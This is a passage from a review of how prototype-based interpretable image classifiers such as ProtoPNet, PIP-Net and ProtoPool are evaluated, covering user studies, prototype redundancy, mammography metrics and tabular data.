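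The experiment also lacks a control with randomly paired patches, which would show how much of the 40% is due to any two bird heads looking somewhat alike. The closest comparison is with ACE. ProtoPNet's matches were acceptable only about ten points more often than pairs of patches from the same ACE concept. *ProDG* (2026), which generates pictures to serve as prototypes for an existing classifier, includes a control of this kind, in which participants choose between an explanation based on the classes that the model activated most strongly and one based on random classes.

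Davoodi and colleagues attribute the poor matches to the fact that these networks can classify a photograph correctly as long as it is closer to the right class's prototype than to the others, however far it is from all of them. Suppose the closest patches in a photograph of a cardinal have squared distances of 4 from the cardinal prototype and 9 from the jay prototype. Under ProtoPNet's formula, the similarity scores are 0.22 and 0.11, compared with 9.21 for a perfect match. If the model gives both prototypes the same weight and ignores matches with other classes, it labels the bird a cardinal although neither match is close. In an extreme case, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy on the seven ImageNet groups with only one prototype per group, although the matches looked very unlike their prototypes.

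How the regions are drawn may also be partly to blame. If the outline is in the wrong place, people reject a comparison that the model never made. Region size may matter too. Davoodi and colleagues suggest that Deformable ProtoPNet and SPARROW did worse because their smaller patches leave less room for incidental similarity around the edges. If so, people may have accepted some of the other models' matches because of surroundings that those models didn't use.

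Drawing matches more precisely doesn't necessarily make them easier to understand. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues redrew ProtoPNet's matches with PRP, the method that traces a score back to the pixels, and found the new maps more precise but not always more convincing. For the red-breasted merganser, a diving duck, one prototype showed the back of the head, but PRP highlighted beaks. They based this assessment on their own reading of a few examples. The crowd experiment would need to be repeated with PRP to tell bad matches from badly drawn ones.

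Ratings of a newer method are also lukewarm. Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues (2026), in *PiPS*, explain segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image instead of the image as a whole. Their method takes a trained model and recombines its feature channels so that each one responds to a compact area, without changing the model's output. It then pairs patches of the new image with training patches that activate the same channel. In the user study, 26 people rated the explanations from 1 to 5:

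| Question | Average rating | Meaning of a 3 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar is the prototype to elements of the image? | 3.15 | Partially similar |
| Do the prototypes in one row share a coherent idea? | 3.56 | Partially consistent |
| Can you see the prototype's feature in the image? | 3.60 | Hard to tell |

Adamczyk and colleagues describe the similarity rating as positive because it is significantly above the midpoint of 3 (p = 0.043). But the midpoint means "partially similar", so participants on average rated the prototypes as only slightly more than partially similar.

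The statistical significance is also doubtful. The test statistic for 26 people could be at most 351 with one value per person, but Adamczyk and colleagues report 3,410.5. They must have pooled several ratings from each person and treated them as independent, which tends to make p-values too small. The study also had no comparison group for these questions, so we can't tell whether another method would have done better.

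The order of the three ratings is still informative. People rated the training patches as more consistent with one another than similar to the new image. They could usually find the feature somewhere in the image, even when they rated the prototype as only moderately similar. For instance, a user might see wheels in both pictures without thinking the wheels look alike.

### Predicting the label without looking at the pictures

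Participants rejected most of ProtoPNet's matches in the second experiment, yet in the third they predicted its output correctly 96.01% of the time, which seems contradictory. Davoodi and colleagues take the high scores in the third experiment to mean that participants could generally understand how these models, except ProtoPool, reach a decision.

Each explanation showed the ten strongest prototypes, from any class, next to their matches in the photograph. Each pair was labelled with a number for the prototype's class and with a confidence, which was the prototype's similarity score as a percentage of the highest score. Davoodi and colleagues used only photographs that the model labelled the same way with these ten prototypes as with its full set. Participants guessed which class number the model had chosen.

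Participants can solve this task without looking at the pictures. Suppose six of the ten rows show the number 17, with confidences of 100%, 92%, 85%, 78%, 70% and 65%. Two rows show the number 42, with 90% and 75%, and two show the number 8, with 80% and 66%. The confidences add up to 490 for class 17, 165 for class 42 and 146 for class 8, so the answer is 17. Picking the most frequent number would give the same answer.

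For ProtoPNet, adding up the confidences almost reproduces the model's own calculation. Let g₁ be the highest similarity score in the photograph and gᵢ the score in row i. The total for a class c is:

total for c = sum of gᵢ / g₁ over the rows numbered c

Dividing every score by g₁ doesn't change which class has the highest total. If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and 0 for the others, the model would choose that class from these ten prototypes. Because of the way the photographs were selected, the full model chooses it too. ProtoPNet's final weights are not exactly 1 and 0, so picking the class with the highest total could occasionally fail, but someone who saw only the numbers should get nearly every answer right.

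The instructions encouraged this method by explaining that the AI chooses according to how similar and how frequent the prototypes are, and by telling participants to guess by looking at the class numbers. Participants earned a reward only if they did sufficiently better than chance, which gave them a reason to use whatever method worked. Nobody knows how many ignored the pictures, but the 96.01% result can't show that anyone needed them.

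*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), a paper on explanations written by language models, describes the general problem that correctly predicting a model's output isn't evidence of a good explanation if the explanation simply restates that output. Its remedy is to identify the cases where an observer could predict the output from the explanation alone and analyse them separately. This leakage is a fault in the test, not necessarily in the explanation. ProtoPNet's scoring sheet, for example, should lead to the model's label because it is the calculation that produced the label.

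Replacing class names with numbers stops participants from using what they know about birds, but it does not prevent leakage, because they can still count how often a number appears. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a related failure in tests that use language models as participants, where explanations revealed which class each anonymous label stood for. The paper recommends adding a baseline that measures this leakage. For the experiment by Davoodi and colleagues, the equivalent would be a group that saw the numbers and confidences with the pictures blanked out. Participants who saw the pictures would have to do better than that group to show that the pictures helped.

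ProtoPool's 48.77% is also weak evidence about its pictures. Its prototypes can belong to many classes, but Davoodi and colleagues listed only the three classes most strongly associated with each prototype. This makes adding up the confidences unreliable, because a prototype may have supported the winning class without that class appearing in its row. The result does show that sharing prototypes between classes makes ProtoPool's sums hard to follow, at least in this format. The figure may even be too high, since few of ProtoPool's decisions remained after the photographs were selected.

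Davoodi and colleagues left out ProtoTree partly because its tree doesn't fit their format, and partly because they say HIVE had already found the tree structure interpretable. The second reason is questionable, because HIVE's participants understood only a simple example tree, and ProtoTree's own explanations hardly helped them spot wrong predictions.

Leakage also explains how people could score 96.01% here and 54.5% in HIVE's distinction task with the same type of model. Davoodi and colleagues supplied the scores and class numbers, and excluded photographs for which ten prototypes weren't enough. HIVE showed separate sets of prototypes for the model's four leading classes, without scores and in random order, so participants could only compare pictures. The gap can't be due to HIVE asking for the right class rather than the model's choice, because the model had classified all of HIVE's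 ProtoPNet photographs correctly, so both questions had the same answer.

HIVE's participants seem to have compared the pictures as intended. In the distinction task, they rated the similarity of the prototypes at 2.9 out of 4 on average for the class they chose, and 2.1 for the other classes. They may have chosen first and adjusted their ratings to fit. But if they did choose by similarity, the class that looked most similar to them was the model's choice only about half of the time.

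### What "this looks like that" can mean

People accepted prototypes more often than matches for all seven methods, and the gap was widest for the methods with the best prototypes. It was 52 percentage points for TesNet and 55 for ProtoTree, compared with 25 for ProtoPNet and 15 for SPARROW. If both experiments had used the same prototypes, people would have accepted TesNet's prototype but rejected its match in at least 52% of cases. This is only a rough estimate because the samples differed. Matches also had to meet a stricter standard, since both patches had to show the same thing, whereas a prototype only had to show part of a bird.

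Sinhamahapatra and colleagues inspected ProtoPNet's prototypes themselves and came to the opposite view. They thought most prototypes could be matched to somewhat similar patches in test images, but were hard to understand on their own. Seeing a patch in two photographs may help a viewer work out what it shows. But their examples also included bad matches, such as a prototype of a snowmobile's skis that matched wheels, tracks and the whole vehicle. The crowd experiment is better evidence because it used far more cases and people who had no part in the research.

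People can often recognise the prototype in a "this looks like that" explanation, but they frequently don't think the matched patch looks like it. The match means only that the network's features for this patch are closer to the prototype than its features for the rest of the photograph. A high score therefore doesn't show a birdwatcher that the two patches share a visible marking. In these experiments, the network's similarity scores disagreed with people's judgements on ordinary photographs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues needed specially designed noise or compressed images to produce such a disagreement.

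Davoodi and colleagues recommend looking at a model's top prototypes together, since the others may explain the decision even if the strongest match looks wrong. This is reasonable advice for inspecting a model, but their prediction experiment doesn't support it, because participants could have made their predictions from the class numbers alone.

A fairer test would ask people to find the match before showing it to them. *DisParQ* (2026) uses such a task with 120 participants. They see pictures of one concept that the model has learned, then choose which of four marked regions in a new image corresponds to it, or answer "none of the above". The right answer is the region where the model locates the concept. Participants see no scores or class numbers, and they can't persuade themselves that the model's match is right because they haven't seen it yet.

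## How many prototypes does an explanation need, and how many repeat each other?

Researchers who show prototype explanations to people usually shorten them, because nobody can consider 2,000 matches before accepting a label. Davoodi and colleagues showed ten matches, and Kim and colleagues showed only the last two steps of a ProtoTree path. Shortening works only if the remaining matches are enough to account for the decision. The matches also need to differ, since a user learns little more from ten matches than from one if they all show the same wing.

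### Four measures of size

A model's global size is the number of prototypes that its final layer uses. It matters most to someone checking a classifier before relying on it, because each prototype is another picture to inspect. Someone reading a single explanation cares more about how many prototypes are active for that image. In ProtoTree, about eight are active, the length of a path through the tree. ProtoPNet gives every prototype some score in every image, so an evaluator has to choose a cut-off above which a prototype counts as active.

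The other two measures describe the final layer, in which each weight links one prototype to one class. Sparsity is the percentage of these weights that are zero. A prototype with zero weight for a class does not affect that class's score. The negative-to-positive ratio compares the weights that count against a class with those that count for it. Schlinge and colleagues prefer a low ratio because decisions then rest on parts that are present rather than on reasoning by elimination.

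*ProtoMask* reports global size and both final-layer measures for four models on CUB. The paper's own model, also called ProtoMask, uses a segmentation model to cut each photograph into pieces and passes each piece through the network separately. All four models use a ResNet50, and the figures are averages of four training runs.

| Model and photographs | Prototypes used | Weights that are zero | Negative-to-positive ratio | Accuracy |
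|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, cropped | 2,000 | 99.4% | 0.16 | 68.6% |
| ProtoPNet, uncropped | 2,000 | 83.8% | 0.82 | 63.5% |
| PIP-Net, cropped | 1,029 | 99.1% | 0 | 74.4% |
| PIP-Net, uncropped | 575 | 99.7% | 0 | 71.8% |
| ProtoPool, cropped | 205 | 97.4% | 0.32 | 67.7% |
| ProtoPool, uncropped | 205 | 99.5% | 0.01 | 67.2% |
| ProtoMask | 2,000 | 99.5% | 0.01 | 73.0% |

The accuracies are lower than in the original papers, partly because the training settings were not optimised for each model.

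Sparsity percentages can make large differences look small. ProtoPNet's final layer has 400,000 weights, one for each pairing of its 2,000 prototypes with 200 classes. If each prototype supported only its own class, 2,000 weights would remain, or 10 per class, and sparsity would be 99.5%. Sparsity is 99.4% for cropped photographs, which leaves about 13 weights per class, and 83.8% for uncropped photographs, which leaves about 325, many of them negative.

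Only PIP-Net reduced its global size during training. It started with 2,048 possible prototypes and dropped more than a third of them on every dataset, whereas the other models kept the number their designers had chosen. Cropping had no consistent effect on PIP-Net's size. Without cropping, the model used fewer prototypes for birds and dogs but more for cars (720 instead of 496).

The smaller PIP-Net for birds isn't clearly easier to understand. A user would have fewer pictures to inspect, but more of what they showed would be background, such as grass and branches. On uncropped photographs, background made up 77% of the area that its strongest prototypes highlighted, compared with 62% on cropped ones.

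### Keeping only the strongest matches

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues tested how short an explanation can be by removing prototypes from trained models. For each CUB test photograph, they kept only the most active prototypes, from 1 to 100, and checked whether the model still chose the same label. The label didn't have to be correct, because the aim was to see whether the remaining prototypes could reproduce the full model's choice.

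ProtoPNet and Deformable ProtoPNet usually reached the same decision with relatively few prototypes as with all of them. ProtoPool did so in only 12% of cases with ten prototypes, and in 39% with 100 of its 202. An explanation that shows ProtoPool's ten best matches would therefore usually leave out prototypes the model needed to reach its label, even though the matches shown are real.

ProtoPool is therefore one of the smallest models, but its explanations are among the longest, probably because its species share prototypes. When one prototype supports several species, a strong match raises all their scores, so the winner's lead may come from many weaker matches. The test may also somewhat overstate how long ProtoPool's explanations need to be, because it ranks prototypes by how active they are rather than by how much they add to the winning class's score.

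ProtoPNet's good result is consistent with the average of 314 prototypes that Soria and colleagues reported, because their figure is the number needed to guarantee a label, and far fewer can be enough to reproduce it.

A scoring sheet could help by showing whether the displayed matches alone produce the same label. In the earlier example, three cardinal prototypes and three jay prototypes all score 2.40, so a sheet with those six matches would show a tie, and the user would know that the deciding evidence was missing.

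### Redundancy and collapse

Some prototypes in a long explanation may be redundant because they repeat one another. Researchers call it collapse when a class's prototypes converge on a single region or feature. ProtoPNet's training does little to prevent this. Its cluster cost requires only one close match per training image, so ten copies of the same wing prototype can satisfy it as well as ten different ones.

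Estimates of redundancy depend on what counts as a repeat. *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* compared the vectors of ProtoPNet's prototypes. Among the 9,000 possible same-class pairs, it found 63 identical pairs and another 93 close enough to count as visually similar, together less than 2% of the total. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues looked at the pictures and found that the ten prototypes of a class were often redundant and missed some of its distinct parts. Both findings can be true, because two prototypes can show the same wing and still have clearly different vectors.

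Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, measure repetition by location. For each photograph, they draw a box of fixed size around the best match of every prototype of the correct class. They then calculate the overlap of each pair of boxes, which is the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover:

distinctiveness = 1 − average overlap of all pairs

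If two of three boxes coincide and the third overlaps neither, the pairwise overlaps are 1, 0 and 0, and distinctiveness is 67%. The table gives results on CUB with five prototypes per class and the same vision transformer for every model.

| Model | Distinctiveness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 10.3% | 88.1% |
| ProtoPNet | 12.0% | 88.2% |
| Huang and colleagues' model | 72.1% | 90.1% |
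| TesNet | 81.9% | 90.4% |
| ProtoPool | 89.6% | 89.9% |
| Zhu and colleagues' model | 94.5% | 90.8% |

ProtoPNet's five boxes almost coincide, but its accuracy is within three points of the best, so accuracy is a poor indicator of collapse. The severity of collapse also depends on the network and the method used to draw the regions. In *ProtoMask*, which used a ResNet50 and drew the regions with PRP, ProtoPNet scored 55% and PIP-Net 87% on a similar measure. The ProtoMask model scored only 22%. *ProtoMask* concluded that the model had many duplicate prototypes, probably because the segmentation rarely produced the same small parts in different photographs and could reliably find only large pieces, such as the whole bird.

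Zhu and colleagues avoid collapse by grouping the patches of each class into clusters of roughly equal size and using each cluster's average as a prototype. They warn that prototypes can score well on distinctiveness by matching different bits of background, and one of their experiments shows this. When they left the background patches in the clustering, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 64.3% and part consistency from 66.4% to 28.4%, but distinctiveness fell only from 96.7% to 92.7%. They therefore add a comprehensiveness score, which compares the combined area of the matches with the outline of the bird.

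### Keeping prototypes at right angles

*This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training makes prototype collapse almost inevitable. Late in training, a classifier tends to pull all the features of a class towards their average, because tight groups are easier to separate, a process known as neural collapse. If every patch of a cardinal ends up with nearly the same vector, that vector is the best position for all ten cardinal prototypes.

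Earlier models such as TesNet use a penalty to discourage prototypes of the same class from repeating each other, but the classification loss can outweigh it. AMP, by Jia and colleagues, returns the prototypes of each class to exact right angles after every training step, so no two can become the same vector. It also penalises prototypes whose similarity maps overlap, and gives each prototype a weight that can fall to exactly zero. AMP starts with ten prototypes per class, but most bird photographs end up with three active prototypes and most car photographs with four.

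Removing the right-angle rule lowered AMP's accuracy on CUB from 88.4% to 85.2% and its part consistency from 76.8% to 65.0%. Removing the overlap penalty lowered them less, to 88.1% and 74.6%. These results show the rule is useful but are indirect evidence about repetition, because the main tables don't include a measure of overlap. In a study with 50 participants, Jia and colleagues report that AMP's regions seemed more distinct than those of ProtoPNet and TesNet.

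Prototypes with perpendicular vectors can still match the same place in an image. For example, a crest with the vector (0.7, 0.7) matches the prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally well, so both could highlight the crest. This is why AMP also needs the overlap penalty.

OPAL, whose prototypes are also at right angles, shows how large the problem can be. Carretero and colleagues count how many different cells of the feature grid a class's prototypes choose as their best match:

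collapse = 1 − (different cells − 1) / (prototypes − 1)

If five prototypes are matched to three different cells, the collapse score is 1 − 2/4, or 50%. Average collapse on CUB was 1.7% with competition between prototypes for each position, but 77.3% when Carretero and colleagues switched it off, even though the prototypes were still perpendicular. The measure can understate repetition because it counts prototypes in neighbouring cells as completely different even if both show the bird's head.

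### One attention head per prototype

In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) separate the prototypes by giving them different inputs. Their model, DAPL, adds a self-attention layer, which lets each position in the image draw on information from the others. The layer runs in ten parallel versions, called heads, that tend to pick up different patterns. Each class has ten prototypes, each of which receives the output of only one head. An extra training term pushes the prototypes of different heads further apart.

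Two scores based on CUB's parts measure the result. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that match some part with the share of parts that some prototype matches. If eight of ten prototypes land on parts but reach only three of the 15 parts between them, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and coverage is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.32. The other score is:

diversity = 1 − (redundancy + imbalance) / 2

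Redundancy is the overlap between prototypes that match the same part. Imbalance is zero when the prototypes are spread evenly over the 15 parts and 0.93 when they all match a single part.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 76.1% | 0.443 | 0.152 |
| ProtoPShare | 74.4% | 0.594 | 0.184 |
| PixPNet | 76.7% | 0.250 | 0.450 |
| DAPL | 81.6% | 0.589 | 0.277 |
| DAPL with foreground training | 81.7% | 0.596 | 0.427 |

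Separate heads and the extra term raise diversity from ProtoPNet's 0.152 to 0.277. Foreground training, which uses outlines of the birds to penalise matches on the background, adds a larger gain, raising diversity to 0.427. ProtoPNet doesn't use these outlines, so part of DAPL's advantage comes from additional information rather than its design. PixPNet can have the highest diversity despite the lowest coverage because the redundancy measure excludes prototypes that match no part.

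Lin and Wright also found that prototypes can be pushed too far apart. Coverage was 0.523 when the extra term had almost no weight and peaked at 0.600 with a moderate weight. At higher weights it fell to between 0.434 and 0.579, perhaps because the differences between prototypes no longer corresponded to bird parts.

### Is diversity good in itself?

Repeated prototypes can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If five cardinal prototypes all match the crest with a score of 2.40, the sheet shows five matches that add up to 12.0, and the user may take them for five separate reasons. Replacing five identical prototypes with one that has five times the weight would give the same total in every photograph. The explanation would be shorter and just as complete, and it would make clear that the model relied on one observation.

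Merging prototypes that are similar but not identical changes the model. ProtoPShare merges similar prototypes after training, including those of different classes. In Lin and Wright's comparison, it had higher coverage than ProtoPNet, but its accuracy was 1.7 points lower.

Spreading prototypes across different parts of the object is harder to justify when one feature decides the class. If two bird species differ only in throat colour and a model has learned this, a faithful explanation should point to the throat. Adding matches for the wing, tail and belly would make the explanation more diverse but would not help a user understand why the model chose one species over the other.

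Some models favour such matches by design. OPAL gives a class the highest score when all its prototypes respond equally. With five prototypes, evidence concentrated in one of them gives only 1/√5, or about 45%, of the similarity that equally strong evidence would give if spread evenly. This scoring rewards finding five pieces of evidence even if the class has only one distinguishing mark.

Whether preventing collapse improves accuracy depends on the images. It raised OPAL's accuracy by 3.6 points on birds, 4.8 on cars and 2.1 on flowers. On the pet and dog datasets, the collapsed version was slightly more accurate (93.2% compared with 92.8%, and 87.2% compared with 86.9%), although it had lost more than 93% of its possible variety in location. Differences this small could be chance, but they give no sign that using several locations helped the model tell breeds apart, and the face may be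 enough to identify a breed.

Carretero and colleagues also varied the number of prototypes per class. With one, OPAL was on average about one point less accurate than an ordinary network, and with three, five or ten it was about 1.25 points more accurate. With ten, a few prototypes drifted to uninformative regions or the background, which suggests that many classes don't have ten useful parts.

Nauta and Seifert argue that the best explanation size depends on how many features the task requires and how much time and attention the user has. This favours models such as AMP, which can drop prototypes that a class doesn't need, over models with a fixed ten per class. To check whether the remaining prototypes really differ, researchers could cover the region of the strongest match and see whether the other matches still support the label. If covering a bird's throat always changes the label,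 the wing and tail matches were not enough to support it, even if their boxes looked distinct.

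## Do findings from bird photographs hold for medical images and other data?

Many of the scores described so far can be computed only because CUB labels the same 15 body parts in every photograph. Medical images rarely have comparable labels. An abnormality can appear almost anywhere in a mammogram, and labelling it takes expert knowledge that crowd workers don't have. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* uses three public collections of mammograms, only one of which records the type of abnormality in each image.

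Missing labels affect training as well as evaluation. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (Vasilakakis and Iakovidis, 2026) builds prototypes from images of the digestive tract, each divided into 196 patches. Two of the three datasets have labels only for whole images, so every patch gets the label of its image. Healthy tissue next to a lesion is then labelled abnormal, and Vasilakakis and Iakovidis acknowledge that this may bias the abnormal prototypes towards the surroundings. They argue that their model is interpretable because its rules have at most about seven conditions and each prototype can be displayed as a real patch. These properties make the rules easier to read, but a prototype labelled abnormal could still show healthy tissue.

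Errors are also harder to see in medical images. A layperson can tell that a model is wrong to match a bird's head to a stomach, but two grey patches of breast tissue may look alike to them even if only one contains a tumour. *Deep Prototype Learning* warns that prototypes can respond to text markers on X-rays, image edges or coloured patches on the skin instead of disease. It suggests adding a known marker to some training images, counting how often the prototypes respond to it, and measuring accuracy once the marker is gone. This test needs no expert labels.

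### Seven measures for mammograms

*Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* presents the most detailed attempt to replace CUB's part scores. Its framework uses CBIS-DDSM, a set of 3,103 mammograms labelled benign or malignant. The annotations locate each abnormality and classify it as a mass or a calcification (a calcium deposit). They also describe the shape and margin of each mass, and the form and distribution of each calcification. These descriptions combine into 132 categories, such as "oval mass with a well-defined margin".

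For each prototype, the evaluator takes the ten training images with the highest scores and cuts out a patch of 130 by 130 pixels at each match. A patch shows an abnormality if it contains the abnormality's centre. A prototype is relevant if at least one of its ten patches does so, and it belongs to the category that appears in most of them. The seven measures are:

- **Compactness:** the number of prototypes with a non-zero weight in the final layer, and the average number that contribute to one prediction
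- **Relevance** = relevant prototypes / all prototypes in use
- **Specialisation** = average purity of the relevant prototypes, with categories of abnormality in place of body parts
- **Uniqueness** = different categories among the relevant prototypes / relevant prototypes
- **Coverage** = different categories among the relevant prototypes / 132
- **Localisation** = area shared by the patch and the marked abnormality / total area they cover, averaged over test images
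- **Class-specificity** = relevant prototypes that give their largest weight to the right class / relevant prototypes, where the right class is the one most common for that category

In one training run, PIP-Net used 48 prototypes, of which 16 were relevant, so its relevance was 16/48, or 0.33. Those 16 belonged to 10 categories, so its uniqueness was 10/16, or 0.625. Its coverage was only 10/132, or 0.08.

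The paper compares this with a run of BRAIxProtoPNet++, a version of ProtoPNet that also learns from an ordinary whole-image classifier and takes each prototype from a different training image. Of its 400 prototypes, 135 were relevant, and these belonged to 33 categories. Its uniqueness was much lower, at 33/135 (0.24), but its coverage was higher, at 33/132 (0.25). PIP-Net's relevant prototypes repeated categories less often, but they represented fewer than a third as many kinds of abnormality. Even if all 16 had belonged to different categories, coverage would have reached only 0.12. A model with a single relevant prototype would have perfect uniqueness, so the paper recommends reading uniqueness together with relevance and coverage.

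### Results for three models

The table shows averages over three training runs. All three models use a ConvNeXt network. AUC is the chance that a model scores a malignant image higher than a benign one, so guessing would give 50%.

| Measure | ProtoPNet | BRAIxProtoPNet++ | PIP-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes in use | 400 | 400 | 90 |
| Prototypes contributing to one prediction | 398 | 400 | 27 |
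| Relevance | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Specialisation, mass or calcification | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Specialisation, shape of mass | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Specialisation, margin of mass | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Specialisation, form of calcification | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Specialisation, distribution of calcification | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Uniqueness | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Coverage | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
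| Class-specificity | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Localisation, strongest prototype | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Localisation, ten strongest prototypes | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| AUC | 77% | 79% | 75% |

The prototype models were nearly as accurate as an ordinary ConvNeXt classifier, which reached an AUC of 80%. But for about two thirds of their prototypes, none of the ten best matches showed a marked abnormality. Some prototypes showed normal tissue or the black background, and on another dataset several of ProtoPNet's prototypes showed the same chest muscle.

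Relevance is a lenient measure, because a prototype counts as relevant if just one of its ten patches hits an abnormality. A patch covers about 1.4% of the image, so if each image had one abnormality and the patches fell at random, about 13% of prototypes would count as relevant. If the breast filled half of the image and the patches fell at random within it, about 25% would. The observed 28% to 36% is not far above that. ProtoPNet's lead is also unreliable, since its relevance had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs.

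The specialisation scores are low in large part because many patches show neither a mass nor a calcification, so the scores don't by themselves show that prototypes mix the two. If all ten of a prototype's patches showed one or the other, the more common type would appear in at least five, and purity would be at least 0.5. BRAIxProtoPNet++ averages 0.22, so even for its relevant prototypes, more than half of the patches on average must show none of the marked abnormalities. The five specialisation rows also can't be compared with one another, because they appear to average over different sets of prototypes. A patch that shows an oval mass also shows a mass, so a prototype can't be purer for shape than for type, yet BRAIxProtoPNet++ scores higher for shape.

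Class-specificity also has a chance level. With two classes it is 0.5, because a prototype that favoured one at random would be right half the time. ProtoPNet's score of 0.52 is barely above that. PIP-Net's 0.65 is better, but it is based on fewer relevant prototypes.

The test itself may partly explain some low scores. The training set has 2,458 images for 132 categories, an average of about 19 each, so some categories probably have fewer than ten examples. Even a perfect prototype for a category with four examples could show that category in at most four patches. The localisation score depends on patch size, so a 65-by-65-pixel abnormality would score only 0.25 even if it were entirely inside the patch. Misplaced regions, like those Xu-Darme and colleagues found on birds, could also make a relevant prototype look irrelevant. A patch outside the marked abnormality may still show something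 a radiologist would consider, but the paper leaves evaluation by such experts to future work.

### How medical researchers assess explanations

*Deep Prototype Learning* covers studies up to November 2026. It found 486 that use prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them in depth. Only 26 of the 101 show users a prototype as an image part or a whole case. Four of the 26 test whether the explanation is faithful, and two test it with people. Most of the others show a few hand-picked images, check whether the highlighted regions overlap lesions marked by experts, or report scores for the prototypes themselves.

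These counts describe new designs better than everyday practice. For classification and segmentation, the survey excluded preprints and studies that applied an existing model to new data, so it may have missed evaluations of established models. It found visible explanations in 17 of the 22 classification studies but in none of the 27 segmentation studies, where prototypes mostly help models learn from few labelled images.

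The survey proposes five questions for evaluating a prototype explanation:

1. If the model also uses other information, does switching off the prototypes change the prediction?
2. Does removing the highlighted region lower the prototype's score?
3. Does removing the prototype change the prediction?
4. Do experts find the prototype clinically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanation than with the prediction alone?

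BRAIxProtoPNet++ shows why the first question is needed, because its ordinary classifier also contributes to the prediction. The mammography framework mainly addresses the fourth question, using annotations in place of experts. A prototype could score well under this framework and still have almost no influence on the predicted label.

Four studies tested faithfulness. On chest X-rays, Gautam and colleagues replaced the pixels that a prototype's map marked as unimportant and checked the prototype's score. The other three studies measured changes in the prediction. One removed parts of brain scans, starting with the most important, another kept only the retinal patches most similar to the prototypes, and the third added artefacts to images and switched off prototypes. None of the four tested both the link from image region to prototype and the link from prototype to prediction.

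Only four of the 26 studies report results on data from a source not used in training, such as another hospital. In the other 22, a prototype that responds to one hospital's text marker could look reliable.

### Studies with clinicians

One of the two user studies in the survey had only two participants, a medical student and a non-expert. The other is the fetal ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, in which explanations did not significantly increase appropriate reliance. *Deep Prototype Learning* reports that the model's predictions reduced the ten clinicians' average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days, and that adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further. The explanations made clinicians more confident but did not significantly change their trust in the model, and some clinicians did worse with them. Missing evidence is unlikely to be the main reason the explanations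 didn't help more, since the four prototypes shown accounted for about 80% of the model's reasoning on average.

*Evaluating the Explainability of Attributes and Prototypes for a Medical Classification Model* (Gallée, Lisson and colleagues, 2024) reports a clinician study that the survey does not count. The study tested Proto-Caps, a model that estimates how likely a lung nodule is to be malignant. Proto-Caps first rates features that radiologists use, such as how round the nodule is and how sharp its edge is. It can show a typical training example for each feature, so each prototype represents a feature named in advance.

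Six radiologists judged 36 nodules. For 12 they saw only the model's prediction, for another 12 they also saw its feature ratings, and for the last 12 they saw the prediction, ratings and prototypes. Half of the predictions in each group were wrong. The radiologists were most accurate with both ratings and prototypes when the model was right, but less accurate with both than with the prediction alone when it was wrong. Adding only the ratings made little difference when the model was wrong. The radiologists' confidence in wrong predictions also tended to rise as they saw more explanation.

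People had similar trouble with bird photographs, although here the participants were experts and the prototypes showed familiar features. The evidence is thin, because each format had only six wrong predictions, or 36 judgements across all the radiologists, and the formats used different nodules. The radiologists also saw flat images instead of the three-dimensional scans they normally use, which Gallée and colleagues think may have made them easier to influence. The model's reported accuracy is 93%, so its explanations would accompany far more right predictions than wrong ones. Whether the benefit would outweigh the harm depends on how serious a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm.

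The radiologists' opinions would not have revealed the problem. Three of the six said the prototypes helped them judge malignancy, and four said they made the work easier. Several valued the explanations as a reminder of the criteria to check.

### Prototypes for tables

Tabular data has no images to compare, but Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) argue in *Overlooked and Underutilized* that prototypes still suit it because people naturally judge things by their similarity to typical examples. A whole row can serve as a prototype, but a row with 500 columns is too long to take in at a glance. Karolczak and Stefanowski therefore favour prototypical parts, which combine ranges of values from a few columns. For example, a prototypical part for "luxury property" could combine a floor area of at least 250 square metres, a distance of at most two kilometres from the centre and a construction date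 of 2020 or later.

The case for prototypes rests largely on psychology. Eleanor Rosch's theory of categories holds that people classify an object by comparing it with a typical member, and Daniel Kahneman distinguishes quick, intuitive judgements from slow, analytical ones. Doctors also compare patients with disease patterns they remember. This supports the idea that prototypes are easy to use, but Kahneman's research also shows that quick judgements of resemblance can be wrong.

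The user studies that Karolczak and Stefanowski cite don't support their argument directly enough. One found that people preferred examples to lists of important features for images, text and audio, but it doesn't settle whether they would for tables. The pair also cite the crowd study by Davoodi and colleagues as evidence that prototypical parts improve interpretability. But its participants rejected more than half of every method's matches, and they could predict the model's output from the class numbers alone.

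Karolczak and Stefanowski also expect users to stop and think when a prototype clashes with their own idea of a category. That didn't reliably happen in HIVE, where people accepted most wrong predictions, or among the radiologists who saw wrong predictions with prototypes. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that the cognitive benefits remain largely unproven in applied, high-stress settings.

Similarity is harder to define for tables. Take a loan applicant aged 40 who earns $30,000. With raw numbers, a 60-year-old who earns $31,000 is closer than a 41-year-old who earns $35,000, because the distances are about 1,000 and 5,000. If age is divided by 10 and income by 10,000, the distances become about 2.0 and 0.5, and the 41-year-old is closer. A user can't tell from the matched rows which scale the model used, and a neural network may learn a more complicated one.

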